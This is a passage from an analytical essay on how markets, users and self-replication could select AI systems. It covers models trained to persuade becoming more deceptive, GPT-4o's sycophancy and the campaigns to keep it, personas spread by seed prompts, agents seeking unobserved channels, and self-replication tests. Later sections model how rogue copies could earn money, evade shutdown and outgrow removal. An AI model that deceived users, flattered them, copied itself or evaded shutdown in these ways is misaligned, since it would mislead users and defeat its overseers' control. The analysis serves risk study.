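The best-known experiment on market pressure and honesty is El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). The title alludes to an essay in which Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off. El and Zou trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience in three settings. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stick to the facts.

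El and Zou had a model write two messages for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who each commented on both messages and chose one. In the simpler training method, El and Zou fine-tuned the model only on the messages that the majority preferred. In the second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They used 1,024 items for training in each setting and another 1,024 for testing, and had GPT-4o compare each message with its source to look for false or harmful content.

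The table shows the second method's results. The win rate is the share of contests that the trained model won against its untrained version, so 50% would mean no improvement. The last two columns give the percentage of messages that misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Setting | Model | Win rate after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
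| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six rows. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts, and both models showed more of each after training. The change can be small. In one sales example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After training by the simpler method, the model praised the case's "high-quality materials". After training by the second method, it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, which the product description did not mention.

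El and Zou express these changes as relative increases, which makes them look dramatic. Qwen's 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is large. But the 14% rise in Llama's misrepresentation, which the paper's abstract also cites, was from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches. With one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, that would be about three more misleading pitches, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama and the rise from Qwen.

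The deception also probably did not cause the higher win rates. Llama's win rate in sales rose by about six points, while only 0.3% more of its pitches were misleading. Even if each of those pitches had turned a certain loss into a win, they would explain only a small part of the gain. More likely, the audience liked vivid and specific pitches, and a model that learns to be specific sometimes makes up details. Llama's social media posts even became more accurate while winning more often. If this explanation is right, a developer could penalise invented details and keep most of the extra sales. But a developer who looks only at sales would have no reason to do so.

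To check the simulated customers against real ones, El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions written by Llama. The people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), which is very close to the simulated figure, so the gain in persuasiveness is probably real. But neither the people nor the simulated customers received the product, discovered that the case was not silicone, and decided whether to buy from the same seller again. The experiment therefore leaves out most of the part of a market in which exaggeration might be punished.

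### The case that markets reward good behaviour

Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that companies, regulators and consumers all push AI developers towards obedient, helpful and cooperative systems. Developers retrain models that they discover deceiving people, so deception currently lowers a model's fitness. Boudry cites Will Rinehart, who has argued that AI companies are racing towards better alignment. Rinehart says that pressure to release new models quickly also gives companies a strong incentive to improve the tools that make those models behave as intended, and that models have scored steadily better on alignment tests.

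This is convincing for faults that customers notice. An agent that ignores its instructions or deletes the wrong files is a bad product. It is less convincing for faults that neither customers nor tests detect, because companies then reward models for passing the tests. Boudry also admits that the pressure to please has made models sycophantic, so buyers sometimes reward behaviour that doesn't serve them.

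Müller, Steels and Szathmáry further object that even if the original developer selects for docility, later stages may select for something else. Platforms may prefer systems that hold people's attention, and markets may reward whoever releases a product first over whoever makes it safe. Boudry accepts this but points out that people are still doing the choosing, as they were when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. Whether people do the choosing matters for predicting whether AI systems will come to act in their own interest, but it matters much less to someone the product harms.

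Hendrycks had argued that competition will favour selfish AI agents. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had not built a formal model before drawing such an extreme conclusion, since evolutionary biology and economics are both full of them. Cowen wrote that any such model should include the facts that people reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, that most people do not look for ruthlessness in an assistant, and that people can use contracts to give AI systems an incentive to do good work.

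The exaggerating sales agents from the earlier example roughly model the first point. Suppose vendors correct nothing, but clients catch and cancel 30% of the exaggerators each year.

The outcome depends on what the disappointed clients do next. If they can recognise honest agents and switch to them, the effect is the same as when vendors made 30% of the copies honest, and the exaggerators' share settles at 10%. If they can't, and choose replacements from the same mixture as everyone else, the exaggerators' share rises from 40%, passes 50% in the ninth year and continues towards 100%. This happens because each exaggerator still leads to 1.05 deployments (1.5 × 0.7), against 1.0 for each honest agent. Clients are equally vigilant in both cases, so Cowen's first fact is not enough to settle the question, because people can be pleased by the wrong agent and replacing it only helps if they can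 identify a better one.

Cowen's second point draws on principal-agent economics, which studies how to pay someone whose work you cannot fully observe. If an AI system doesn't mind risk, an employer could in theory tie its pay so closely to results that it does the best possible job. A system that dislikes risk would shirk to some extent, as people do, and if it shirked altogether we might stop investing in it. For now this applies more naturally to vendors than to their software, because an AI sales agent has no use for a bonus, though agents that trade on their own account would be different. The furniture wholesaler could pay its vendor only when customers keep what they buy. Exaggeration would then earn the vendor less, giving it a reason to run fewer copies of the agents that exaggerate.

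### What American companies are buying

The House chairs' letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), mentions competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation as reasons buyers choose one model over others. The chairs' final report reaches much the same conclusion. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the preceding year, and the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest ranking the committees reviewed.

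These figures probably overstate how much companies depend on Chinese models. A download may be only a brief experiment, and the chairs, who were arguing for restrictions, cited three companies that they call illustrative. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found in August that open-weight models of any origin were still far from the norm in large businesses, outside some niches such as highly regulated industries. Several executives were only experimenting with them. One, Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear, was attracted by lower costs, faster responses and less risk that an AI lab would launch a competing product. Nowlan planned to send some of the company's prompts to an open-weight model if it made financial sense.

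Nobody in these accounts wanted a model that was hard to replace, and several of the reasons suggest that buyers wanted the opposite. A company that runs a model on its own servers and can send each prompt to a different one is trying not to depend on any supplier. A market full of such buyers would select for interchangeable models, and the filtered sales agent's odd file format would make them less likely to choose it.

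Buyers do not seem to be selecting strongly for safety either. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told The Record that companies "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". Montgomery favours a tougher line on China, so his view is to be expected, but every account of these decisions mentions price, and the concerns about safety come mainly from people outside the companies.

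Traits that buyers ignore can still spread, as exaggeration did in the example of the cheapest vendor. Airbnb presumably chose Qwen without caring how it answers questions about the Tiananmen Square protests, because guests seldom ask, but those answers spread along with the model. Download counts don't show whether buyers want a trait or it just happens to come with a low price. To find out, someone would have to compare models of equal cost and ability that differ in honesty, and see which ones companies still use a year later.

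## How users keep and spread AI systems

People who talk to a chatbot every day influence what its developer builds next, usually without meaning to. They rate its answers, keep using it, recommend it to friends, recreate its character in another company's product, or protest when the developer withdraws it. Developers can use ratings to change a model's weights during training and return visits to help choose between finished versions, and protests can lead them to keep a version in service. All three effects occurred with GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 and kept as the default model in ChatGPT for more than a year.

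### Ratings and return visits

OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

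*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how this version came to be released. Engineers made many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tested those on a sample of users. People preferred the answers of one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH too readily flattered people and prolonged conversations. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company relied on the user data and released HH to all users on 25 April.

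Many users complained at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing HH three days later. This removed only part of the problem, because OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was itself one of the updates Sam Altman, the chief executive, called too sycophantic.

Within a few days, users had selected both for and against the flattery. The test counted everyone's reactions, including people who enjoyed the flattery or didn't notice it, while the complaints came from people who noticed it and minded.

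Ratings of Anthropic's Claude show the same weakness. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave these a thumbs-up more often than average, including when they had visibly adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted, and many of these users said they regretted it. Users therefore seem to give low ratings for this sort of harm mainly when they recognise it.

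A bias in the ratings does not always reach the model. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then had a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer, pick the best. Picking from more answers did not change the rate of disempowering ones much, so the preference model did not correct the problem, but it also did not amplify it as the raw ratings might have.

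Return visits are a broader measure, and OpenAI has tracked them since 2023. As a spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people also return to a chatbot because it is useful. But a developer who selects for return visits will favour flattery whenever it brings people back. In October 2025, two months after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

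### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Psychiatrists who compared the two found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. They protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts tagged #keep4o on the social network X from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. More than half fitted none of the study's categories. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The posts came from 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how most users felt.

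On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that is a share of all users, it understates the model's appeal, since most people used ChatGPT for free and could not choose it. Fortune (2026) reported that during Altman's live podcast appearance in early February, a host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in.

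The second campaign was larger than the first but failed. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the February retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, and has not finished checking the results.

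GPT-4o passes Boudry's test of whether something's propagation depends on what it does. People defended it largely because of how it behaved, and their defence kept it in ChatGPT for about six more months. The model need not have sought this, since OpenAI had trained it partly on what users liked, and users then became attached to the result. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its removal.

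One rescue does not amount to evolution, because producing a selected optimiser would require the traits that people defend to become more common over many rounds. There is some evidence of a first round. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality, so GPT-4o's warmth remained after the model left ChatGPT. But OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o, so inheriting a popular personality did not keep it there for long.

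### Characters that users recreate

Some users try to preserve a particular character, whichever model it runs on. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes characters that began appearing in large numbers in April 2025, mostly in conversations with GPT-4o. They claimed to be self-aware and talked at length about spirals and recursion. Typically, a user announced on Reddit that an AI had "awakened" and then posted its manifestos, until the AI was writing nearly everything on the account. Many users also shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots. Others made "spores", longer records that someone could use to restore one particular character, often in another company's model.

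Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts and recorded 115 cases, but guessed that the true number was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. Lopez also tried a few seeds, and about half produced the right sort of character, even in GPT-5. A reader who had been through a similar episode reported that one short text recreated the same character in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, but that models which reason at length before answering soon dropped it.

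This is good evidence that such characters exist and that users can move them between models, but weak evidence of how common or harmful they are. Lopez did not sample accounts systematically and found few full transcripts. Lopez judged most cases parasitic mainly because the characters reinforced users' false beliefs, and several readers objected that the post had not shown harm in most cases.

It is also unclear how much of the resemblance between characters is inherited. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, and some users were upset to find that other people had "their" insights. Two characters may be alike because GPT-4o tends to produce that character. Researchers could test for inheritance by starting many conversations on the same model with different seeds and checking whether each character resembles the source of its own seed more than the sources of the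 other seeds.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that *s* new characters arise each month without a seed, and that each character leads to an average of *R* more the following month through copying. If *R* is below 1, the number of new characters settles at

*s*/(1 − *R*) per month.

With *s* = 100 and *R* = 0.5, the total is 200 characters a month, half of them copies. If the developer changes the model so that *s* falls to 10, the total falls to 20. If *R* is above 1, the characters keep multiplying even if no new ones arise on their own.

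The removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 was a rough test, since free users did not get it back. Lopez noticed a clear decline that month. In a comment on a later post, *Persona Parasitology*, someone who rechecked the cases they had originally tracked said that only about half were still active in December. The moderator of a forum on AI risk had the impression that such submissions had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level. These declines suggest an *R* below 1, at least without GPT-4o. They do not show what *R* was before the removal, because GPT-4o also sustained existing characters more easily than other models did.

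Later counts measure harm rather than copying. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 cases, collected by the Human Line Project, in which long conversations with chatbots left people confident of outlandish beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that belief in the AI's sentience recurs in the logs it examined, but a person can come to believe this without having seen a seed.

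### Text that passes between AI agents

Lopez also found long exchanges on Reddit between two AI characters. In one, the characters switched to base64, an encoding people can't easily read, and discussed their plans in it. But people probably pasted each message from one chatbot into the other.

On Moltbook, a social site for AI agents that opened in early 2026, agents can post without a person pasting in their messages. A reader of Lopez's post noticed that one agent there, which was calling for channels where agents could talk unobserved, signed its messages with the alchemical symbol for fire. Spiral characters often use that symbol for their self-awareness. The agent may have picked it up from other agents, learned it in training, or been told by its owner to use it. Only the first would be a habit spreading among agents, and the signature alone is not enough to tell which happened. Researchers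 would need the owners' instructions as well as the posts to work out how much of this behaviour comes from people.

### Parasite or popular product

In *Persona Parasitology* (2026), Raymond Douglas works out what would follow if these characters were like parasites. Douglas argues that what spreads is a pattern of text and ideas, and that the character is more like a symptom. A character could therefore be kind and sincere while the pattern behind it harms people, because the pattern's success depends only on whether it gets passed on.

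How a parasite spreads affects how much it harms its host. One that relies on long contact with its host does badly if it disables the host too soon, but one that spreads through a contaminated environment can disable its host quickly and still spread. By analogy, Douglas expects AI characters that have long private relationships with users to be fairly mild, and those that get users to post constantly to be more harmful. Text meant to enter the training data of future models could be the most harmful, since a user has to upload it only once.

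Popular products also need people to spread them, and some harm their users, so comparing GPT-4o to a parasite differs from comparing it to a product mainly in how the thing adapts. GPT-4o was much more like a product in this respect, because parasites adapt by natural selection, whereas GPT-4o's successors changed because OpenAI studied what users said and retrained its models. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* attribute changes in the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant to user feedback.

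Seeds fit the parasite comparison better, since no company designs them, and users and chatbots can rewrite them and keep the versions that work. One reader of Douglas's post objected that nothing here evolves by natural selection, but that objection applies to model weights, not prompts. Still, nobody has shown that seeds get better at spreading from one generation to the next. Douglas predicted that distinct strains, each suited to a different route, would appear within about a year, and wrote that characters still looking much alike in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection. Reports so far describe fewer cases and don't mention new strains. This looks more like a fashion fading after its main product left the market than a parasite adapting to a new host.

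### Retired models in storage

A model can also persist without spreading. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Because the commitment covers popular and unpopular models alike, it doesn't favour any kind of behaviour. A stored model has no descendants unless someone runs it again or trains another model from it.

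OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to software developers after removing it from ChatGPT, but not the version that many people had campaigned for. Wu notes that the latest fixed version developers can use dates from November 2024, before the updates of spring 2025. OpenAI closed developers' access to the later ChatGPT version on 17 February 2026.

Only 3.5% of the #keep4o posts that made a demand asked for long-term preservation or independent use. Wu's category for these demands includes both archiving old versions and publishing their weights. An archived version would stay where the company stored it, but if OpenAI published GPT-4o's weights, the warmth that led users to defend it could again affect how many copies people run.

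## Copying and self-support without human help

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o over its users' protests because the users had no copy of the weights. A system that could keep itself running would need neither its owner's approval nor its users' affection, but it would have to do several things that people now do for it:

1. Obtain its weights, or those of another model that it can run on.
2. Find hardware.
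3. Set up a working copy there.
4. Cover its running costs, by earning money or by using hardware that someone else pays for.
5. Avoid removal.

Making a copy of itself is trivial for an open-weight model and very hard for a frontier model on its developer's guarded servers. For both, keeping the copy running for months is much harder.

### Copying an open-weight model

In 2025, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills needed for self-replication one at a time. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 types of task. This standard is lenient, since a model can meet it with a 7% chance of success per attempt. In a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues, a small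 open-weight Qwen model made a working copy of itself in 70% of attempts, but it already had access to the machine it copied itself to. Air and colleagues then showed that some newer models can complete the whole process, including hacking into the other machine, on test machines that were deliberately made vulnerable.

Anthropic published a more specific warning in October 2026. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied whether models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when doing them all in sequence. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman calculate that small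 models will reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the tests left out some security steps, so the sequence would be harder to complete on real devices.

Small errors add up over a long sequence. A model that gets each of five steps right 80% of the time gets all five right only 33% of the time. But a self-replicating system can fail often and still spread, because a failed attempt usually leaves the original running and matters mainly if it alerts someone. If a copy makes 40 attempts a month and 5% of them succeed, it produces two new copies on average.

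In most of these tests, researchers told the model to copy itself, so the results show what models can do but give little evidence of what they would do unprompted. Air and colleagues cite a separate 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a computer cluster and were under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar test, in which an agent has to keep a service available while an automated process periodically shuts parts of it down. Making another copy is a reasonable way to do that job, so an agent that does so may be reasoning like the planning sales agent, with no interest in its own spread.

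Selection does not depend on why the copying began. If someone releases an agent with instructions to copy itself, its descendants can vary and compete just as they would if it had started copying itself without being told to.

### Copying a guarded frontier model

A closed model such as Claude or GPT normally has no access to its own weights, so the closed models that Air and colleagues tested could only install copies of an open-weight Qwen model. If we trace descent through weights, those copies belong to Qwen's lineage, whichever model installed them. A closed model could still have descendants in a looser sense if it passed its instructions and notes to the copies.

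The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions a laboratory study in which a model copied code and weights to new servers when it had the opportunity. However, the weights were not really the model's own, though the researchers had told it they were. The study is evidence that a model may try to copy itself, but not that it could get past a company's security.

A frontier model might instead run without permission inside the company that built it, where the weights and hardware are already in place. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed this risk for February and March 2026. According to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR concluded that companies' internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that it would probably fail if people actively investigated it or tried to shut it down. The agents could obtain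 computing power with employees' credentials, but they could not reliably hide extensive tampering with logs or keep running once detected. METR also found no evidence that they were funding themselves. Such a deployment would remain on machines that the company could switch off.

### Lasting for months

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, described a large gap between laboratory demonstrations and robust persistence. Models could not yet reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers, or work unsupervised for long enough to carry out complex plans. Agents have improved since then. The identity checks also would not stop the system in Zhou and Freeman's scenario, because it spreads through other people's devices instead of renting computers.

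Zhou and Freeman expect such a system to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. They also expect it to be slow, with a doubling time of days. To persist outside a test, a copy would have to survive restarts, software updates and suspicious owners, all on hardware not designed to run a language model.

Some security experts think the subject attracts too much attention. One told Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*) that criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks are a more realistic near-term concern than "a frontier model roaming the internet like a digital organism". Such attacks will probably cause most of the early harm, but criminals might also release a self-replicating system. Boudry, who is generally sceptical about AI takeover, finds it plausible that someone will eventually release one,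 by accident or on purpose.

### When a population of copies grows

METR (2024) concluded that rogue AI agents (those that no person or organisation controls) seemed to face no decisive barriers to multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or millions of people. METR had at first expected a shortage of revenue to hold them back, but changed its mind after identifying many areas in which even fairly weak agents might make money.

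A simple formula shows how much money they would need. Suppose that each copy earns *r* a month and costs *c* a month to run, that a new copy costs *k*, and that a share *d* of all copies is shut down each month. A copy's monthly profit pays for (*r* − *c*)/*k* new copies, and a share 1 − *d* of the old and new copies survives. Each month, the number of copies therefore changes by the factor

(1 − *d*) × (1 + (*r* − *c*)/*k*).

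If *r* is $1,200 and both *c* and *k* are $1,000, each copy can pay for a fifth of a new one every month. Each month, the population then grows by 8% if 10% of the copies are shut down, and shrinks by 4% if 20% are. It stays steady at a shutdown rate of about 17%. The table shows what each copy would have to earn to keep the population steady at other shutdown rates, with the same costs.

| Copies shut down each month | Average life of a copy | Monthly earnings needed per copy |
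|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 months | $1,111 |
| 20% | 5 months | $1,250 |
| 50% | 2 months | $2,000 |
| 90% | About 1 month | $10,000 |

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states two conditions for an agent to support itself. Its expected revenue must cover its operating costs, and it must start new copies faster than others shut down old ones. The paper's formula connects these conditions because profit pays for the replacements. An agent that only just covers its costs can persist for a while, but its lineage disappears if people shut down its copies.

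At 8% growth a month, a single copy would take about seven and a half years to become a thousand and 15 years to become a million. It might not get that far, because a copy with no savings needs five months to pay for its first offspring and has a 41% chance of being shut down within that time. The population sizes that METR had in mind require much higher profits. If each copy earned $5,000 a month, the population would reach a million in about 15 months even if half the copies were shut down every month.

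Earnings would fall as the copies competed with one another. Suppose that clients spend $1 million a month on the kind of work these copies do, and that one copy can earn at most $1,200 of it. If 10% are shut down each month, the population stops growing at 900 copies, each earning $1,111. Raising the shutdown rate to 16% reduces the population only to 840, but at 20% it dies out. Enforcement could therefore seem to have almost no effect until the shutdown rate passed the break-even point.

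The result is also very sensitive to *k*. If a new copy cost $100 instead of $1,000, a population earning $1,200 per copy could survive the loss of two thirds of its members every month. A copy on rented hardware probably costs more than $100, since someone has to pay its rent until it starts to earn. On hijacked devices, however, the owners pay for the hardware and electricity, so the copies need no income. Their numbers depend on how quickly they reach new devices and how quickly owners remove them. If the number of copies doubled every five days without removals, owners would have to clean about 13% of the affected devices every day to stop the growth.

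### What selection would favour

When people choose AI systems, a system's fitness depends on what those people like. In a population that supports itself, fitness is the growth factor in the formula, so selection would favour any inherited trait that raises earnings, lowers costs or helps copies avoid removal. For example, if two variants start in equal numbers and differ only in that one loses 10% of its copies each month and the other loses 15%, the first will outnumber the second by about two to one after a year. This holds whether its copies last longer because they hide better or because they annoy fewer people.

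Selection could also work against the person who released the system. Qu and colleagues describe several ways copies might share their income with their developer. In one, each copy keeps its own wallet and passes part of its surplus to the developer once its balance exceeds a set level. Qu and colleagues expect that arrangements that pay the developer will appear before fully independent ones, because the income gives developers a reason to build such agents.

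Suppose the copies in the first example gave their developer half their profit. Each could then pay for only a tenth of a new copy a month, and with 10% shut down, their numbers would shrink by 1% a month. If an error stopped the payments in one copy, its descendants would increase by 8% a month on average and could eventually replace all the other copies. These descendants would be clear examples of selected optimisers, acting as if they kept the money in order to spread.

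Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for revenue might drift into illegal work if it pays better. Whether copies doing illegal work would spread faster than those doing legal work depends partly on enforcement. If illegal work raised earnings to $1,500 a month and the share of copies shut down to 30%, the copies doing it would increase by 5% a month, compared with 8% for those doing legal work. If the authorities shut down only 20%, the copies doing illegal work would increase by 20% a month and overtake the others.

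### What agents can earn

Qu and colleagues count five running costs: the model, other tools, servers, payment fees, and failed attempts. They cite about $1 an hour for running the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 in some configurations, which is roughly $730 a month. The $1,000 in the example is therefore a reasonable order of magnitude, though some agents cost far more.

There is much less evidence on earnings. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. At that rate, it would make about $870 a month, more than the cost of running MiniMax M2.5 continuously. But the earnings and the running cost come from different systems, and one week of income from a new source is weak evidence of what an agent would earn over a year.

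The Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark, tested agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and 3D animation. One leading agent, Manus, had a success rate of 2.5%. If every job paid $200, an agent with that rate would have to attempt 146 jobs a month to cover $730 in costs. It would fail about 142 of them, and a freelancing platform would presumably ban it before it got that far. Agents have improved greatly since then, and earnings could rise very quickly with reliability. At a success rate of 50%, an agent could cover the same costs by attempting seven or eight jobs a month.

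In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude ran a small automated store in the company's office for about a month. Even a healthy profit would not have shown that an agent can support itself, because Anthropic provided the premises and the model. Qu and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks rarely measure revenue and operating costs together, so an agent can score well on a task that would lose it money.

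Some agents have received large sums without doing ordinary work. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes Terminal of Truths, a chatbot with its own social media account that began as performance art. It persuaded the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in bitcoin, and a cryptocurrency associated with it briefly reached a total value of $1 billion. But few agents could count on a patron or a speculative craze, and if such a chatbot were copied, interest in it would probably not grow in proportion to the number of copies.

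Qu and colleagues answer that an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow line of work, or only some of the time. That is true of a single agent with savings, but a growing population needs a surplus large enough to replace its losses. The narrower the line of work, the sooner the copies will exhaust the demand for it.

### The Spore.fun experiment

For several years, people have been trying to build software that supports itself with the income it earns. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) reports a 2022 trial of such a program on a test network, where the currency has no real value. The stated goal was to create artificial agents that live for themselves rather than serve as tools for humans.

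Spore.fun, launched by Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team on 25 December 2024, used real money. Each agent issued its own meme coin (a cryptocurrency that people buy mostly as a joke or a gamble), promoted it on the social network X and paid for its computing from the proceeds. The agents ran on hardware that prevents even its owner from seeing or changing what a program does. If a coin's total value reached $500,000, its agent created offspring with randomly altered settings, such as how often to post. If the coin fell short after a set period, such as 14 days, the agent was supposed to destroy itself.

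The experiment therefore had variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. Hu and Rong followed it for several months, analysing 17,214 posts by the original agent along with financial records and two interviews with developers. The original agent had two offspring, called Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one agents. The average number of offspring per agent was 2 in the first generation, 3 in the second, about 0.7 in the third, 0.25 in the fourth and 0 in the fifth.

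By 18 May 2025, the original agent was still running but all of its descendants were gone, so it had persisted without spreading. Its coin was worth $1.1 million in total, and its wallet held about $114,000, enough for running costs of $1,000 a month for more than nine years if the holdings kept their value. The agent had covered its own costs for nearly five months, much longer than a typical laboratory test.

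Selection probably did not improve the agents much. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" when Adam and Eve appeared that both coins attracted a lot of money almost immediately, so their early success owed more to timing than to anything they had inherited. Later agents met "snipers", traders and bots that bought up a new coin the moment it appeared and left little for anyone else. Hu and Rong describe the response as an arms race between predators and prey. But the defences were revisions to the launch procedure, apparently written by the developers, and did not come from the random changes in the agents' settings. With only 14 agents, useful changes had little chance to arise and spread.

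The Spore.fun experiment was only partly an example of the ecosystem scenario, in which systems reproduce outside human control. Nobody chose which agents to run, but people decided whether to buy the agents' coins. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this type have depended on meme coins alone, so a change in one platform's rules could end their income.

### Computer worms and viruses

Self-copying programs have spread outside their makers' control for decades. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, infected millions of Windows computers and was still on many of them ten years later. It changed several times in its first few months, but only because its makers released new versions. After they stopped, the remaining copies kept spreading but did not get any better at it.

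Most malicious software can persist and spread without human help but seldom adapts without a human author. Boudry mentions viruses built to alter their own code so that antivirus programs fail to recognise them. These changes mostly affect how the virus looks rather than what it does, so selection has little variation in behaviour to build on.

Boudry considers computer viruses the closest analogue to AI that reproduces in the wild, and he finds the comparison reassuring. A new virus may have an advantage at first, but defenders update their protection long before it reaches every computer, and this contest has continued for decades without a true catastrophe. He expects the same of self-replicating AI, with well-behaved AI systems helping to hunt down the others. He thinks the outcome would differ only if a rogue system improved itself too fast for anyone to respond.

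The record is good evidence about programs that cannot change their own behaviour, but AI agents can change theirs. Zhou and Freeman note that, unlike ordinary malware, a self-replicating model could work out how to use unfamiliar devices. In their tests, a model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Qu and colleagues similarly point out that an agent could refine its tactics according to what had worked. If it passed its notes to its copies, they would begin with what it had learned. The copies would then differ from one another, so Boudry and Friederich's reason for treating viruses as marginal cases would no longer apply.

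In other respects AI agents are worse at spreading than viruses. A traditional worm can be a tiny file that runs unnoticed on almost any computer, whereas even a small language model takes up gigabytes and uses a lot of computing power, so it spreads more slowly and is easier to notice. Running a language model on a device such as a smart oven may also make the device work badly, which gives its owner a reason to reset it. These disadvantages will shrink as developers make small models more capable, but for now they are probably the main reason to expect *d* to be high.

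Attempts to remove copies can also make the survivors harder to remove. In their article on evolvable AI, which Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to the way antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. It happens only if copies inherit differences in how well they evade removal. Conficker's copies lacked such differences once its creators had abandoned it. If a self-replicating AI system did escape, investigators could look for these differences by comparing copies captured months apart. The first clear sign that the system was evolving in a way that worms and viruses rarely have would be a defence that no person had written and that was more common in later copies because those without it had been removed.

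## AI systems that design their successors

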